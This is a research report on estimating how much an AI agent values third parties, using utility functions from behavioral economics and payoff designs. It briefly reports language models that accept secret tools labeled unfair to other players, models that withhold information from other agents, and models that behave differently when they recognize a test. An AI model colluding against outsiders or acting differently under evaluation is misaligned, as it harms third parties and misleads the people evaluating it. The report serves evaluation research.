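# Estimating how much an AI agent values outsiders by varying the payoffs

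## What the outsider weight is and when choices reveal it

An AI agent's outsider weight is a number for how much it values a gain or loss to someone outside its group, relative to an equal gain or loss to itself. Researchers can estimate it from the agent's choices, using methods that behavioral economists developed for people. Suppose two agents can each gain 10 points by acting together, but a third party loses 5 points if they do. In two other versions of the choice, the third party loses 15 or 40 points. An agent that joins in at 5 and 15 but declines at 40 is trading its group's gain against the third party's loss at some rate, which a researcher can roughly estimate from the loss at which the agent stops.

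The agent under study and its partner form a coalition, meaning they can act together and share the gain. The outsider is a third party who is affected by their action but has no say in it. A familiar human example is sellers who collude to keep prices high, with the buyers as outsiders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion, along with miscoordination and conflict, as one of three ways in which systems of many AI agents can fail.

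Payoffs are amounts of money or points. People in laboratory experiments can usually exchange points for cash. A language model has no such use for them, so interpreting its choices as trade-offs requires assuming that it treats the points as real stakes. Every payoff below is a change compared with not taking the joint action. The agent gains s and its partner gains p, so the group gain is G = s + p. The outsider harm is h, which is negative if the outsider benefits. The harm ratio is r = h/G. In the opening case, s and p are both 10, G is 20, and the three harms give ratios of 0.25, 0.75 and 2.

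### From payoffs to a weight

*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of the economics research, defines a person as having a social preference if somebody else's material payoff enters their utility, the quantity their choices tend to increase. A person will give up money to raise another's payoff if they put a positive weight on it, and to lower it if the weight is negative. Much of the research uses one-off, anonymous experiments, because people who expect to meet again may be kind to gain future benefits or a good reputation. Giving the outsider no move helps for the same reason, since it then can't repay the agent or retaliate within the game.

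With three parties, the simplest utility function is a weighted sum:

U = own payoff + α × partner's payoff + ω × outsider's payoff

Here α is the weight the agent puts on its partner's payoff, ω is the weight it puts on the outsider's payoff, and its own payoff has a weight of 1. An agent with ω = 1 counts a point lost by the outsider as heavily as a point it loses itself. At ω = 0 the outsider's losses don't affect its choices, and at a negative ω the agent would give up some of its own payoff to cause them. The weights summarize the agent's choices and don't show what, if anything, it feels. Richer utility functions let the weight depend on other things, such as who is ahead, but the weighted sum is enough to show how choices give information about ω.

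The joint action changes the agent's utility by s + αp − ωh. The agent takes the action if this sum is positive and declines if it is negative, though actual agents choose with some noise, which estimation has to allow for. In the opening case, the utility of an agent with α = 0.8 and ω = 0.3 changes by 10 + 8 − 0.3h. This is 16.5 when the harm is 5, 13.5 when it is 15, and 6 when it is 40, so the agent takes the action at all three levels of harm.

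### Where the two benchmark agents disagree

Two extreme agents serve as benchmarks. The total-welfare maximizer has α = 1 and ω = 1, so it counts everybody's points the same. The coalition-payoff maximizer has α = 1 and ω = 0, so it counts its partner's points like its own and ignores the outsider's. Because α is 1 for both, their choices depend on the group's total gain G but not on how the group splits it. The total-welfare maximizer acts if G exceeds h, and the coalition-payoff maximizer acts if G is positive.

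They can therefore disagree in two ways only:

- The group gains and the outsider loses more than the group gains (G > 0 and h > G). The coalition-payoff maximizer acts and the total-welfare maximizer declines.
- The group loses and the outsider gains more than the group loses (G < 0 and h < G, so that h is negative and larger in size than G). The total-welfare maximizer acts and the coalition-payoff maximizer declines.

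Apart from ties, they make the same choice everywhere else. Both act if the group gains and the outsider either benefits or suffers a harm smaller than G. Both decline if the group loses and the outsider either is harmed or gains less than the group loses. In both regions where they disagree, the harm ratio is above 1 because h and G have the same sign and h is larger in magnitude.

The table shows this for the opening case and for two mirror-image cases in which each group member loses 10 and the outsider gains. The numbers in brackets are the changes in utility from acting.

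| Group gain G | Outsider harm h | Total-welfare maximizer | Coalition-payoff maximizer | Agent with α = 0.8, ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | acts (+15) | acts (+20) | acts (+16.5) |
| 20 | 15 | acts (+5) | acts (+20) | acts (+13.5) |
| 20 | 40 | declines (−20) | acts (+20) | acts (+6) |
| −20 | −15 | declines (−5) | declines (−20) | declines (−13.5) |
| −20 | −40 | acts (+20) | declines (−20) | declines (−6) |

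Of the three versions in the opening case, only the one with a harm of 40 distinguishes the two benchmark agents. Both agents make the same choices in the first two versions, so repeating those would not show a researcher which agent was choosing.

But the agent in the last column, with ω = 0.3, gives the outsider some weight and still chooses exactly as the coalition-payoff maximizer does in all five rows. Its switching point, the harm at which it stops joining in, is h = 60, where 18 − 0.3h reaches zero. In general the switching point is (s + αp)/ω, so a researcher who knows α can calculate ω by dividing s + αp by the switching point. Testing only a few fixed harms gives a range for ω. If α is 1, an agent that acts at 15 and declines at 40 has an ω between 20/40 and 20/15, or 0.5 and 1.33. An agent that acts at all three harms has an ω below 0.5, which could be 0.3, 0 or negative, which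 would mean spite. The researcher can narrow the range by designing the payoff grid to include harms near the switching point.

The calculation also requires α. An agent with no concern for its partner (α = 0) and an ω of one sixth also stops at a harm of 60, because 10 divided by one sixth is 60. Varying only the harm therefore cannot distinguish this agent from the one with α = 0.8 and ω = 0.3.

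### Why cooperation between two players leaves the weight open

Most games that researchers have given to language models have no outsider. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each can betray the other or keep quiet. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both betray. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of how language models behave in such dilemmas, uses a version in which a player who cooperates loses 1 unit and the other player gains 2.

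In that version cooperation changes the agent's utility by −1 + 2α, whatever the partner does. The outsider's payoff, if one insists on writing it down, is the same in all four outcomes of the game, so the ω term is the same for both options and cancels. The agent cooperates if α is above 0.5. Both benchmark agents have α = 1, so both cooperate every time. A model that cooperates in 1,000 rounds out of 1,000 could have an ω of 1, 0 or −1, and another thousand rounds would not help. Statisticians say in such a case that the data do not identify the parameter. (Repeated play adds strategic reasons to cooperate, which make α harder to read as well.)

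The story of the two suspects arguably contains an outsider, the public, which loses two convictions if both keep quiet. A language model that knows the story may take the public into account. But the payoffs do not quantify the public's loss, so a researcher could not convert the model's choices into a weight.

Adding a stated harm to an outsider lets the game distinguish a coalition-payoff maximizer from a total-welfare maximizer. If each act of cooperation also takes 3 units from an outsider, the change in utility becomes −1 + 2α − 3ω, which is +1 for the coalition-payoff maximizer and −2 for the total-welfare maximizer. *Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018) compares how people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with and without harm to outsiders. If people have social preferences over outcomes, harm to outsiders should make collusion harder to sustain. Under sociological theories of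 group ties, cooperation between two people may instead grow stronger when outsiders would gain from its collapse. In the notation used here, that effect would appear as a higher α or a negative ω, so even the sign of the outsider weight has to be estimated.

### Why estimate a weight and not count harmful choices

Counting how often an agent accepts offers that are unfair to outsiders is simpler than estimating its outsider weight, and for some purposes it is enough. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve language models a secret tool in four-player games. The tool was either a private channel to one other player or a strategic hint for the pair, and the offer described it as unfair to the remaining players. Ten of the models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused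 every such offer. When the wording was neutral, Qwen accepted the channel in 58% of offers and the hint in 90%, while Claude accepted the channel in 100% and the hint in 49%.

The experiment tested whether models accept a collusive advantage when someone offers it. These rates are much less informative about how the models weigh other players' losses, because the offer didn't quantify the harm or the gain. A model might accept because it gives those losses no weight, or because it expects them to be small. Refusals are ambiguous too. Claude also refused tools that were open to all players on equal terms, whereas Qwen always accepted them. Claude's refusal of the unfair tools is therefore weak evidence that it was concerned for the players they would hurt.

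The rate of collusion also depends on which harms the experimenter happened to include. The experiment defines collusion as a choice by which the members gain and the others lose. All three versions of the opening case fit this definition, including the one where the outsider loses 5 and the group gains 20. A total-welfare maximizer would "collude" in two of the three versions. The agent with ω = 0.3 would do so in all three, but if somebody added a version with a harm of 80, it would do so in three out of four.

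A weight, by contrast, yields predictions for payoffs that nobody has tested. Suppose a researcher has estimated α = 0.8 and ω = 0.3 from choices in which the two members split the 20 points equally. If the partner now gets all 20, the agent should stop joining in at a harm of about 53 (16/0.3). If the agent itself gets all 20, it should stop at about 67 (20/0.3). The researcher can easily test both predictions. If the agent stops at 30 in the first case and 200 in the second, the weights or the utility function are wrong.

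Research on people gives some reason to think that this can work, although results from different experiments long looked contradictory. People who decide alone how to divide a sum with a stranger give away around 20% of it on average, and people who can veto an uneven division often do so even though both sides then get nothing. Yet when several people compete to accept the same offer, vetoes become rare and the proposer keeps most of the money. As Fehr and Charness recount, fairly simple utility functions go a long way towards explaining both patterns without supposing that people's preferences change between experiments. The weighted sum above is not one of those functions, because the gifts require a positive weight on others and the vetoes a negative one, so a constant ω is best treated as a first approximation. For language models, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly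 Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found that models of choice fitted in one game kept some predictive value in others, although preferences from standard elicitation tasks did not consistently predict play.

### Measuring properties of agents

The case for estimating a weight resembles a more general argument in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay by Cecilia Elena Tilli for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. The essay argues, for four reasons, that another round of classic games with language models will not show how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

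1. The games are too simple to generalize from, while in complex scenarios it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
2. Language models react strongly to wording that has nothing to do with the structure of the game, and they have probably met the classic games in their training data.
3. Current agents are not very strategic, so an agent may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goal, and observers may take false comfort from that.
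4. Models sometimes recognize an evaluation and behave differently in it.

Tilli proposes breaking cooperative behavior down into properties of individual agents. Some studies would then establish how each property affects what happens when agents interact, and others would measure how strongly a given agent has it. Researchers can study one property through many different tasks, which makes it easier to separate the property from wording and reasoning skill, and some of those tasks may be harder for the agent to recognize as tests. A 2026 workshop version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, distinguishes properties that an observer can see in an isolated agent from properties that appear only in relation to other agents. An outsider weight estimated from one-sided choices belongs to the first group.

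Three properties on the essay's list bear directly on α and ω. Altruism is the tendency to give up material payoff to benefit others, which corresponds to positive weights. Positional preferences include spite, which corresponds to negative weights. Impartiality concerns whether an agent cooperates better with some counterparties than with others when the difference between them is irrelevant to cooperation. *why another round of prisoner’s dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, a forum copy of the essay, gives humans versus AIs and one company versus another as examples. A gap such as 0.8 for the partner and 0.3 for the outsider looks like partiality in this sense, but the match is not exact, because an outsider makes no move and so is not a counterparty the agent can cooperate with.

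Tilli does not claim that any of these properties is desirable in itself. A separate call for proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism on the grounds that few people would deploy an agent that others can exploit. That concern applies more to a high α than to a high ω, at least in a one-off choice where the outsider cannot exploit the agent.

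Varying the payoffs only partly escapes the four objections. A choice among three columns of points is as artificial as a prisoner's dilemma, and a model may recognize it as a test just as easily. The results on secret tools suggest that wording would matter too. The method handles the third objection better. If an agent is not pursuing anything in particular, its choices will not shift in an orderly way as the harm rises from 5 to 80, and the researcher will see that no weight fits them. A single cooperation rate would not reveal this. The essay's evidence that agents are not very strategic dates from 2024, however, so this objection is probably weaker now. Researchers would still need to check separately whether a weight estimated from such choices carries over to other settings.

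Tilli also sees a use for games in testing predictions about agents whose properties researchers have already measured. An outsider weight makes such predictions possible. If two agents each give the other a weight of 0.8 and the outsider a weight of 0.3, and each gains 10 from a joint action, a researcher can predict before the game starts that they will collude when the outsider stands to lose 50 but not when it stands to lose 70.

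## Choosing a utility function that includes an outsider

The outsider weight is a parameter in a formula, so the same choices can yield different weights under different formulas. Suppose an agent and its partner each gain 10 points by acting together, and the agent stops joining in when the outsider would lose more than 23.3. A researcher using the weighted sum with a known α of 0.8 would calculate an ω of about 0.77. But an agent that merely dislikes being better off than others could stop at the same loss. Both descriptions fit these choices equally well, but they imply different behavior towards an outsider who is richer than the agent.

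The weighted sum can use changes in payoffs, because the starting amounts cancel when we compare acting with declining. Several of the functions below depend on who has more, so they require total payoffs: x for the agent, y for its partner and z for the outsider.

### Linear weights

In totals, the weighted sum is

U = x + αy + ωz

Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, use the same function for conflicts between human groups, with γ in place of ω. They call a negative weight on outsiders "outgroup hate", a weight of zero "outgroup neglect" and a positive weight "outgroup love". A person favors insiders whenever ω is below α, so someone with α = 0.8 and ω = 0.3 favors insiders but still has outgroup love.

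The linear form imposes restrictions that are easy to miss. The sixtieth point of harm counts as much as the first. If every gain and harm becomes ten times larger, the agent prefers the same options. An outsider who owns 1,000 points gets the same weight as one who owns 10. A loss of 5 points to each of two outsiders counts the same as a loss of 10 points to one.

Böhm and colleagues elicited their participants' weights with two sets of six choices. In one set the participant divided money between themselves and an insider, which gives α. In the other the participant's own payoff stayed fixed while they divided money between an insider and an outsider, which gives only the ratio of ω to α. In the running example the ratio is 0.375, so the agent would take a point from its partner if the outsider gained at least 2.7 points from it. (The ratio has no meaning if α is exactly zero.)

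Supporters of two rival German football clubs could then pay to help their own side at the other side's expense. Both measures predicted how much people paid, but together with age and gender they explained only 12% of the variation. In a related game between supporters of the two main US parties, the figure was 4%. Weights from simple choices therefore helped only slightly to predict harm to outsiders in these games. Some of the remaining variation may come from people's beliefs about what other players will do.

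### Extra weight for whoever is worst off

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, proposed that people want to raise everybody's payoff but care most about whoever has least. For three parties their function is

V = (1 − κ)·x + κ·[δ·min(x, y, z) + (1 − δ)·(x + y + z)]

Here min(x, y, z) is the smallest of the three payoffs. The parameter κ measures concern for social welfare and runs from 0, which is pure self-interest, to 1, where the agent's own payoff counts no more than anybody else's. Charness and Rabin call this parameter λ, but this report uses λ for choice precision. The parameter δ sets how the social part is weighted between the worst-off person's payoff and the total. At κ = 1 and δ = 0, the agent is the total-welfare maximizer.

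The outsider's weight follows from comparing what one more point is worth to the agent in different hands. Take an agent that is not itself the worst-off. One more point of its own raises V by (1 − κ) + κ(1 − δ), which simplifies to 1 − κδ. A point for an outsider who is not the worst-off raises the total but not the minimum, so it adds κ(1 − δ). If the outsider is the worst-off, the point raises both and adds κ. Dividing by the value of an own point gives

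ω = κ(1 − δ)/(1 − κδ) when the outsider is not the worst-off

ω = κ/(1 − κδ) when the outsider is the worst-off

When the outsider becomes the worst-off, its weight therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − δ). If the agent has the least, its own points have a weight of 1 and the outsider's points have a weight of κ(1 − δ).

The same formulas give the partner's weight, because nothing in the function refers to group membership. An agent without any group loyalty can therefore look loyal. Let κ be 8/15 (about 0.53) and δ be 5/8, and suppose the agent has 100 points, its partner 20 and the outsider 200. The partner is the worst-off and gets a weight of 0.8, while the outsider gets 0.3. When each member can gain 10, the agent accepts a harm to the outsider of up to 60, as in the running example. But if all three start with 100 points, the outsider becomes the worst-off as soon as it loses a point.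 The two weights then swap, and the agent stops at a harm of about 16 (13/0.8). A researcher who had tested only poor partners would have mistaken the agent's concern for the worst-off for group loyalty.

Charness and Rabin found some evidence that people care about both the minimum and the total. In one of their games, 24 participants chose how much two other people would get, while their own payoff was fixed, and 54% preferred 750 and 375 to 400 each. When the uneven option was 1,200 and 0, only 18% of another 22 participants chose it. In the function above, choosing 750 and 375 requires a δ below about 0.93, and choosing 1,200 and 0 requires a δ below 0.5, provided the chooser is not the worst-off. If the function describes these choices, people differ a lot in δ, although the samples are small.

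Participants also readily set aside concern for the worst-off to punish someone. In two further games, those who could decide which of two people would end up poorest usually picked the one who had turned down an equal split, even if this made the lowest payoff lower still. A partner might provoke this kind of punishment, but an outsider who has no move in the game cannot.

### Inequality aversion and its resemblance to an outsider weight

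Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, start from a different idea. Their inequality-averse person compares their own payoff with everybody else's and dislikes any gap. With three players the function is

U = x − (η/2)·[max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0)] − (β/2)·[max(x − y, 0) + max(x − z, 0)]

The term max(z − x, 0) is the amount by which the outsider is ahead of the agent, or zero if it is not ahead. η measures the agent's aversion to being behind, and β measures its aversion to being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt, who write α for η, assume that β is between 0 and 1 and that η is at least β. The 2 in the denominators is the number of other players.

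Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have β = 0.6, a value they chose to match the offers in bargaining experiments rather than measured in individuals. With this β, while the outsider is poorer than the agent, the outsider's payoff enters U only through −0.3(x − z). Each point the outsider loses therefore lowers the agent's utility by 0.3, just as it would with ω = 0.3.

The coefficient is the same, but the agent trades its own points for the outsider's at a different rate, because its own gains also widen the gap. If the agent is ahead of both others, an extra point for itself is worth only 0.4, so the outsider's weight relative to that point is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the agent and its partner start level with the outsider and gain equally, a point for each of them is worth 0.7 to the agent. A gain of 10 each is then worth 7, and the agent accepts a harm to the outsider of up to 23.3,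 as in the example that opened this section.

If the outsider is richer, the relevant term becomes −(η/2)(z − x), so every point the outsider loses now raises the agent's utility by η/2. Suppose η is 1, the agent and its partner have 100 points each, and the outsider has 300. Taking a joint action worth 10 to each member changes the agent's utility by 15 + 0.5h, for harms up to 190, so the agent finds the action more attractive the more harm it does. It would even give up 10 points, and let its partner lose 10, to take 40 from the outsider. A researcher fitting the weighted sum to these choices would find a negative ω and might call the agent spiteful, even though the same agent would have produced a positive ω with a poor outsider.

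There is much better evidence that people put a lower weight on those who are ahead of them than that they put a negative weight on them. Charness and Rabin asked participants to choose between 400 for each of two people and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other person. About half gave up the 25, although this put them far behind. When the generous option cost them nothing, 31% still refused to let the other person get ahead. A theory of preferences for social welfare correctly predicted 87% of the one-sided choices for which it made a definite prediction, while inequality aversion correctly predicted 46% of those for which it made one. These percentages depend on the games, which Charness and Rabin picked partly because they thought earlier games had made inequality aversion look better than it was.

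Fehr and Schmidt's function also doesn't specify whom the agent compares itself with. They treat this as an empirical question and assume that in a laboratory it is all the players in the game. An outsider the agent doesn't compare itself with has a weight of zero. Because the function divides by the number of others, each outsider counts for less when there are more of them. With one partner and ten poorer outsiders, a β of 0.6 gives each outsider a coefficient of about 0.055. If each of the ten loses 5 points, the agent's utility falls by 2.7, whereas the utility of an agent with a linear weight of 0.3 on each would fall by 15. An estimate from choices with a single outsider is therefore not enough to predict how the agent would treat many.

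### Weights that depend on group membership

The weighted sum allows different weights for the partner and the outsider, but each weight is constant. In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2009) let the weight vary with both group membership and whose payoff is higher.

Chen and Li divided participants at the University of Michigan into two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Group members chatted online to work out who had painted two further pictures. Each participant then divided tokens between two other people. When one came from each group, participants gave the insider more, by about a third of the total. Next, the participants played two-person games, stating for each game what they would do with a member of their own group and with a member of the other. A control group played the games without being divided into groups.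 Across all versions of the experiment, Chen and Li analyzed 562 people and 24 games.

Their function for two people is

U = w × other's payoff + (1 − w) × own payoff

The weight w equals ρ if the other person is poorer and σ if the other person is richer. Chen and Li call ρ charity and a negative σ envy. If the two people belong to the same group, ρ becomes ρ(1 + a) and σ becomes σ(1 + b). A person's own payoff has a weight of 1 − w rather than 1, so we divide w by 1 − w to compare it with ω. The table gives Chen and Li's estimates and the converted weights.

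| | Own group | Other group | No groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| w when the other person is poorer | 0.474 | 0.323 | 0.427 |
| w when the other person is richer | −0.008 | −0.112 | −0.049 |
| Weight per own point, other person poorer | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Weight per own point, other person richer | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The study's best-known results, a 47% increase in charity and a 93% decrease in envy towards insiders, are percentage changes in the estimates of a and b, not in the money people gave away. The charity estimate is 0.474 for insiders and 0.323 for outsiders. Relative to the weight people put on their own points, the weight on a poorer insider is 89% higher than on a poorer outsider. The decrease in envy is a move from −0.112 to −0.008, which is a smaller absolute change than the one in charity.

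When the recipient is poorer, the converted weights of 0.90 and 0.48 are not far from the 0.8 and 0.3 of the running example. But Chen and Li estimated them from games with one other person at a time, so nobody could help an insider by harming an outsider. Applying the estimates to a coalition's choices also assumes that the weights stay the same when an insider and an outsider are both present.

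The control group also helps show whether a gap between α and ω comes from favoring insiders or disfavoring outsiders. For poorer recipients, the division into groups raised w by 0.047 for insiders and lowered it by 0.104 for outsiders, so most of the gap came from disfavoring outsiders. *An experiment on individual ‘parochial altruism’ revealing no connection between individual ‘altruism’* found that the gap came from favoring insiders in a game of contributions to a common pool. People contributed 26% without groups, 40% with insiders and 26% with outsiders, though the statistical support was weak. For an AI agent too, estimates of α and ω cannot distinguish the two explanations without a comparison to choices in which the other parties have no group labels.

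Averages over people also hide large differences. *Identity, Groups & Social Preferences*, by Kranton, Pease and colleagues, describes an experiment at Duke University in which participants repeatedly chose between two ways of allotting income to themselves and another person. They made these choices without groups, in groups based on trivial preferences about poetry, and in political groups. The estimated utility function had one weight on the participant's own income and others on the income gap, depending on who was ahead. If the estimates are converted so that a point of one's own income has weight 1, participants who called themselves Democrats gave a weight of 0.50 to a point for a poorer person in their own political group, 0.05 for a poorer person in the other group, and −0.23 for a richer person in the other group.

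Yet the median participant in that experiment treated both groups alike. In a 2018 draft, *Groupy and Not Groupy Behavior*, Kranton and colleagues report that 34% of participants had the same social preferences towards both groups, while 20% gave up income to lower an outsider's. *Preferences, trust, and performance in youth business groups* found a similar spread in northern Ethiopia, where 17% of young people were spiteful towards outsiders and 3% towards members of their own business group. Favoritism also depends on who the outsider is. Böhm and colleagues tested US participants with two pairs of groups, and participants favored insiders slightly more when they saw the two groups as being in sharper conflict.

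Pooling choices from several language models, or from one model under several prompts, could create the same problem. Suppose half of the agents have an ω of 0.5, half have an ω of 0.1, and all have an α of 0.8. The average ω is 0.3. With gains of 10 each, the first half stop joining in at a harm of 36 and the second half at 180. Between those two levels, the pooled rate of joining in is 50%, which a researcher could mistake for a single agent choosing noisily.

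### A fixed cost for causing any harm

All the functions so far make harm a matter of degree. An agent may instead follow something like a rule against harming third parties. The simplest way to represent this is to add a constant to the linear form. The joint action then changes the agent's utility by

s + αp − ωh − F if h is above zero

s + αp − ωh otherwise

where F is the fixed cost. The idea has a precedent in work by the economists Akerlof and Kranton, in which, as Chen and Li summarize it, people lose utility when they deviate from the behavior expected of their social category. A constant F is a crude version, since breaking a rule badly may feel worse than bending it.

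A rule-following agent with α = 0.8, ω = 0.2 and F = 6 accepts up to 60 points of harm when each member gains 10, because (18 − 6)/0.2 = 60. The linear agent of the running example, which has ω = 0.3 and no rule, has the same limit. If each member gains only 5, the rule-follower accepts up to 15 points and the linear agent up to 30. If each gains 3, the rule-follower refuses to cause any harm, while the linear agent accepts up to 18 points. When the gains are very large, F hardly matters, and the rule-follower accepts more harm than the linear agent because its ω is lower.

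Extreme values of F or ω make the agent's choices hard to interpret. If F is far larger than any gain on offer, the agent refuses every harmful action, so its choices contain no information about ω. If ω = 0 and F = 12, the agent's decision depends on the size of the gain but not the size of the harm. It accepts any amount of harm when each member gains 10, as a coalition-payoff maximizer would, but refuses even the smallest harm when each gains 5.

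A fixed penalty F also distinguishes harming the outsider from failing to help it. The linear form gives the same weight to taking 40 points from the outsider and passing up a chance to give it 40 points, whereas F applies only to taking.

A language model's utility function may well need such a term, since developers train models to refuse some requests outright. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, for example, Qwen2.5-72B refused every unfair tool, which could reflect a high F as easily as a high ω.

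### Harm that counts less as it grows

The remaining candidate drops the assumption that every point of harm counts equally. A convenient form for harmful actions changes the agent's utility by

s + αp − k·h^c

where k is positive and c sets the curvature. With c = 1 this is the linear form and k is ω. With c below 1, each further point of harm counts less than the one before. At c = 0.5 and k = 2.32, the first point costs the agent 2.32, the second 0.96 and the sixtieth about 0.15. No single number is then the outsider weight, and a researcher has to report it at a stated level of harm.

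With α = 0.8, this agent also stops at a harm of 60 when each member gains 10, and it stops at 15 when each gains 5. The rule-follower with F = 6 stops at the same two points, so we couldn't distinguish the two agents by testing only these two gains. When each member gains 20, the linear agent stops at 120, the rule-follower at 150, and the curved agent at 240.

The linear agent stops at a harm ratio of 3 however large the gain, while the curved agent stops at a ratio of 3 when the group gains 20 and at a ratio of 30 when the group gains 200. Someone who tested the curved agent only with small amounts would therefore greatly underestimate the harm it was willing to do for a large gain.

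Evidence from people suggests curvature in the other direction, if anything. Any linear function predicts that someone who can freely divide a sum with another person will give nothing, half or everything, except when options tie. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in which about 60% gave something, but less than half. To explain such gifts, they suggest that each further point of advantage bothers people more than the last. If the same were true of harm, later points would count more than earlier ones, and c would be above 1. But gifts are not harms, and a language model's choices may depend little on whether a number is 200 or 240, so c should be estimated. *Tractable Model* also starts with a linear weight on the other person's payoff, then moves to a more general function with curved trade-offs between the two payoffs.

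Utility can also be curved in gains. If the exponent c is the same for the agent's gains, its partner's gains and the harm, the curvature cancels when the researcher scales everything up. The agent then stops at the same harm ratio at every scale, so scaling alone would not reveal the curvature.

### Telling the functions apart

The weighted sum is still a reasonable starting point because it has only two parameters and ω can be read off directly. Fitting the alternatives as well is most useful when the researcher wants to predict behavior with richer outsiders, more outsiders or larger stakes than in the test. Fitting them requires telling the agent what everybody starts with. If a prompt states only gains and losses, a language model has to guess who is richer, and the functions of Charness and Rabin and of Fehr and Schmidt yield no definite prediction.

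| Function | Parameters | Payoff variation that distinguishes it from the linear form |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | α, ω | None; this is the standard of comparison |
| Charness and Rabin | κ, δ | Same gains and harm, with the outsider worst-off in some choices and the partner in others |
| Fehr and Schmidt | η, β | Same gains and harm, with the outsider poorer than the agent in some choices and richer in others |
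| Group-dependent weights (Chen and Li) | ρ and σ for each group | Insiders and outsiders who are each sometimes poorer and sometimes richer than the agent, with the group labels swapped while the payoffs stay the same |
| Fixed harm cost | α, ω, F | All gains and harms multiplied by a common factor, with some harms close to zero and some exactly zero |
| Curved harm | α, k, c | At least three widely spaced levels of gain, with harms around the switching point at each |

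## Designing the payoffs: size of the harm and its ratio to the group's gain

To estimate an outsider weight, a researcher needs choices that agents with different weights would make differently. The simplest is a one-person choice in which the agent decides for the whole coalition. The prompt lists what the agent, its partner and the outsider each have now, and what each would gain or lose from the joint action. The agent either takes the action or leaves everything as it is. The partner decides nothing, so the agent's guesses about the partner's behavior can't influence its answer, unlike in games where both choose.

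### Step 1: Set the harm ratios

Under the weighted sum, the agent stops acting at a harm of (s + αp)/ω. Dividing by the group gain gives the harm ratio at which it stops:

switching ratio = (s + αp) / (ω × (s + p))

If α is 1, this is simply 1/ω. An agent that accepts a ratio of 2 and refuses a ratio of 3 therefore has an ω between 1/3 and 1/2. Seven ratios from 0.5 to 10 sort agents into eight brackets:

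| Highest ratio the agent accepts | Lowest ratio it refuses | Outsider weight ω, if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | above 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.25 to 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.8 to 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 to 0.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 10 | none | below 0.1, including zero and negative weights |

The ratios are closer together at the low end because a step of the same size covers a wider range of weights there. Between ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, the corresponding weight ω falls from 2 to 0.67, but between 9 and 10 it falls only from 0.11 to 0.10. The ladder has no ratio of exactly 1 because the total-welfare maximizer would be indifferent there, making its answer uninformative.

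Experiments on giving have used a similar range. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) describes an earlier study by Andreoni and Miller in which the price of giving, meaning what the giver lost for each unit the recipient gained, ran from 1/4 to 4. A total-welfare maximizer gives everything when the price is below 1 and nothing when it is above 1. About 14% of Andreoni and Miller's participants fitted this pattern, compared with 2 of the 76 in the experiment by Fisman and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from people who fitted the pattern by accident, because Andreoni and Miller's participants made 8 or 11 choices each and those in the later experiment made 50.

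Three kinds of agent require choices that a researcher could easily leave out.

Only refusing a ratio below 1 shows that an agent's ω is above 1. If the ladder started at 1.25, an agent with an ω of 1 and one with an ω of 3 would both refuse every ratio.

An agent with an ω of exactly 0 accepts every ratio on the ladder, but so does an agent with an ω of 0.05. The researcher can narrow the range with a more extreme choice. If each member gains 1 point and the outsider loses 40, the ratio is 20, and an agent with α = 1 accepts only if ω is below 0.05. To test for negative weights, the researcher can add a choice in which each member loses 1 point and the outsider loses 40, which the same agent accepts only if ω is below −0.05. If the agent accepts the first choice and declines the second, its ω is between −0.05 and 0.05. No finite set of choices can show that ω is exactly 0.

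Harming an outsider when the agent's group neither gains nor loses is poor evidence of spite (a negative ω), because an agent with ω = 0 is indifferent and might choose either option. The evidence is clear only if the agent accepts a loss for its group to harm the outsider, or gives up a gain for its group to stop the outsider from benefiting. Andreoni (2007), in *Giving gifts to groups*, notes that ordinary giving experiments cannot detect such preferences, because selfish and spiteful people both give nothing when giving always reduces their own payoff. Andreoni and Miller also offered some choices in which both people's payoffs could rise, and a significant minority seemed to oppose the other person's gains when inequality was extreme. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which used randomized payoffs, a third of the people choosing had a negative estimated weight on the other person.

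For language models, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives a reason to test for negative weights. Eight widely used models played a game in which agents needed information from one another and lost nothing by sharing it. Some models withheld it despite instructions to maximize the group's success. But they lost nothing by withholding it either, so an indifferent or confused agent could have done the same. Deducting a point or two for withholding would distinguish spite from indifference. The agents were also members of one group, so this is evidence about α more than ω.

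### Step 2: Vary the agent's gain, the partner's gain and the harm independently

If both members receive the same gain in every choice, as in most two-player games, the researcher cannot separate the agent's weight on outsiders (ω) from its weight on its partner (α). When each member gains g, the agent's utility changes by (1 + α)g − ωh, and the switching ratio becomes (1 + α)/(2ω). The choices identify only the inverse of this ratio, 2ω/(1 + α). That value is 1 both for an agent that ignores its partner (α = 0, ω = 0.5) and for one that maximizes total welfare (α = 1, ω = 1). Both switch when the harm equals the group's gain, so adding more equal-gain choices cannot distinguish them.

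Noise in the answers doesn't help tell the two agents apart either. An offer changes the first agent's utility by g − 0.5h and the second agent's by twice as much. If the second agent's choice precision is half the first's, both agents are equally likely to accept any given offer.

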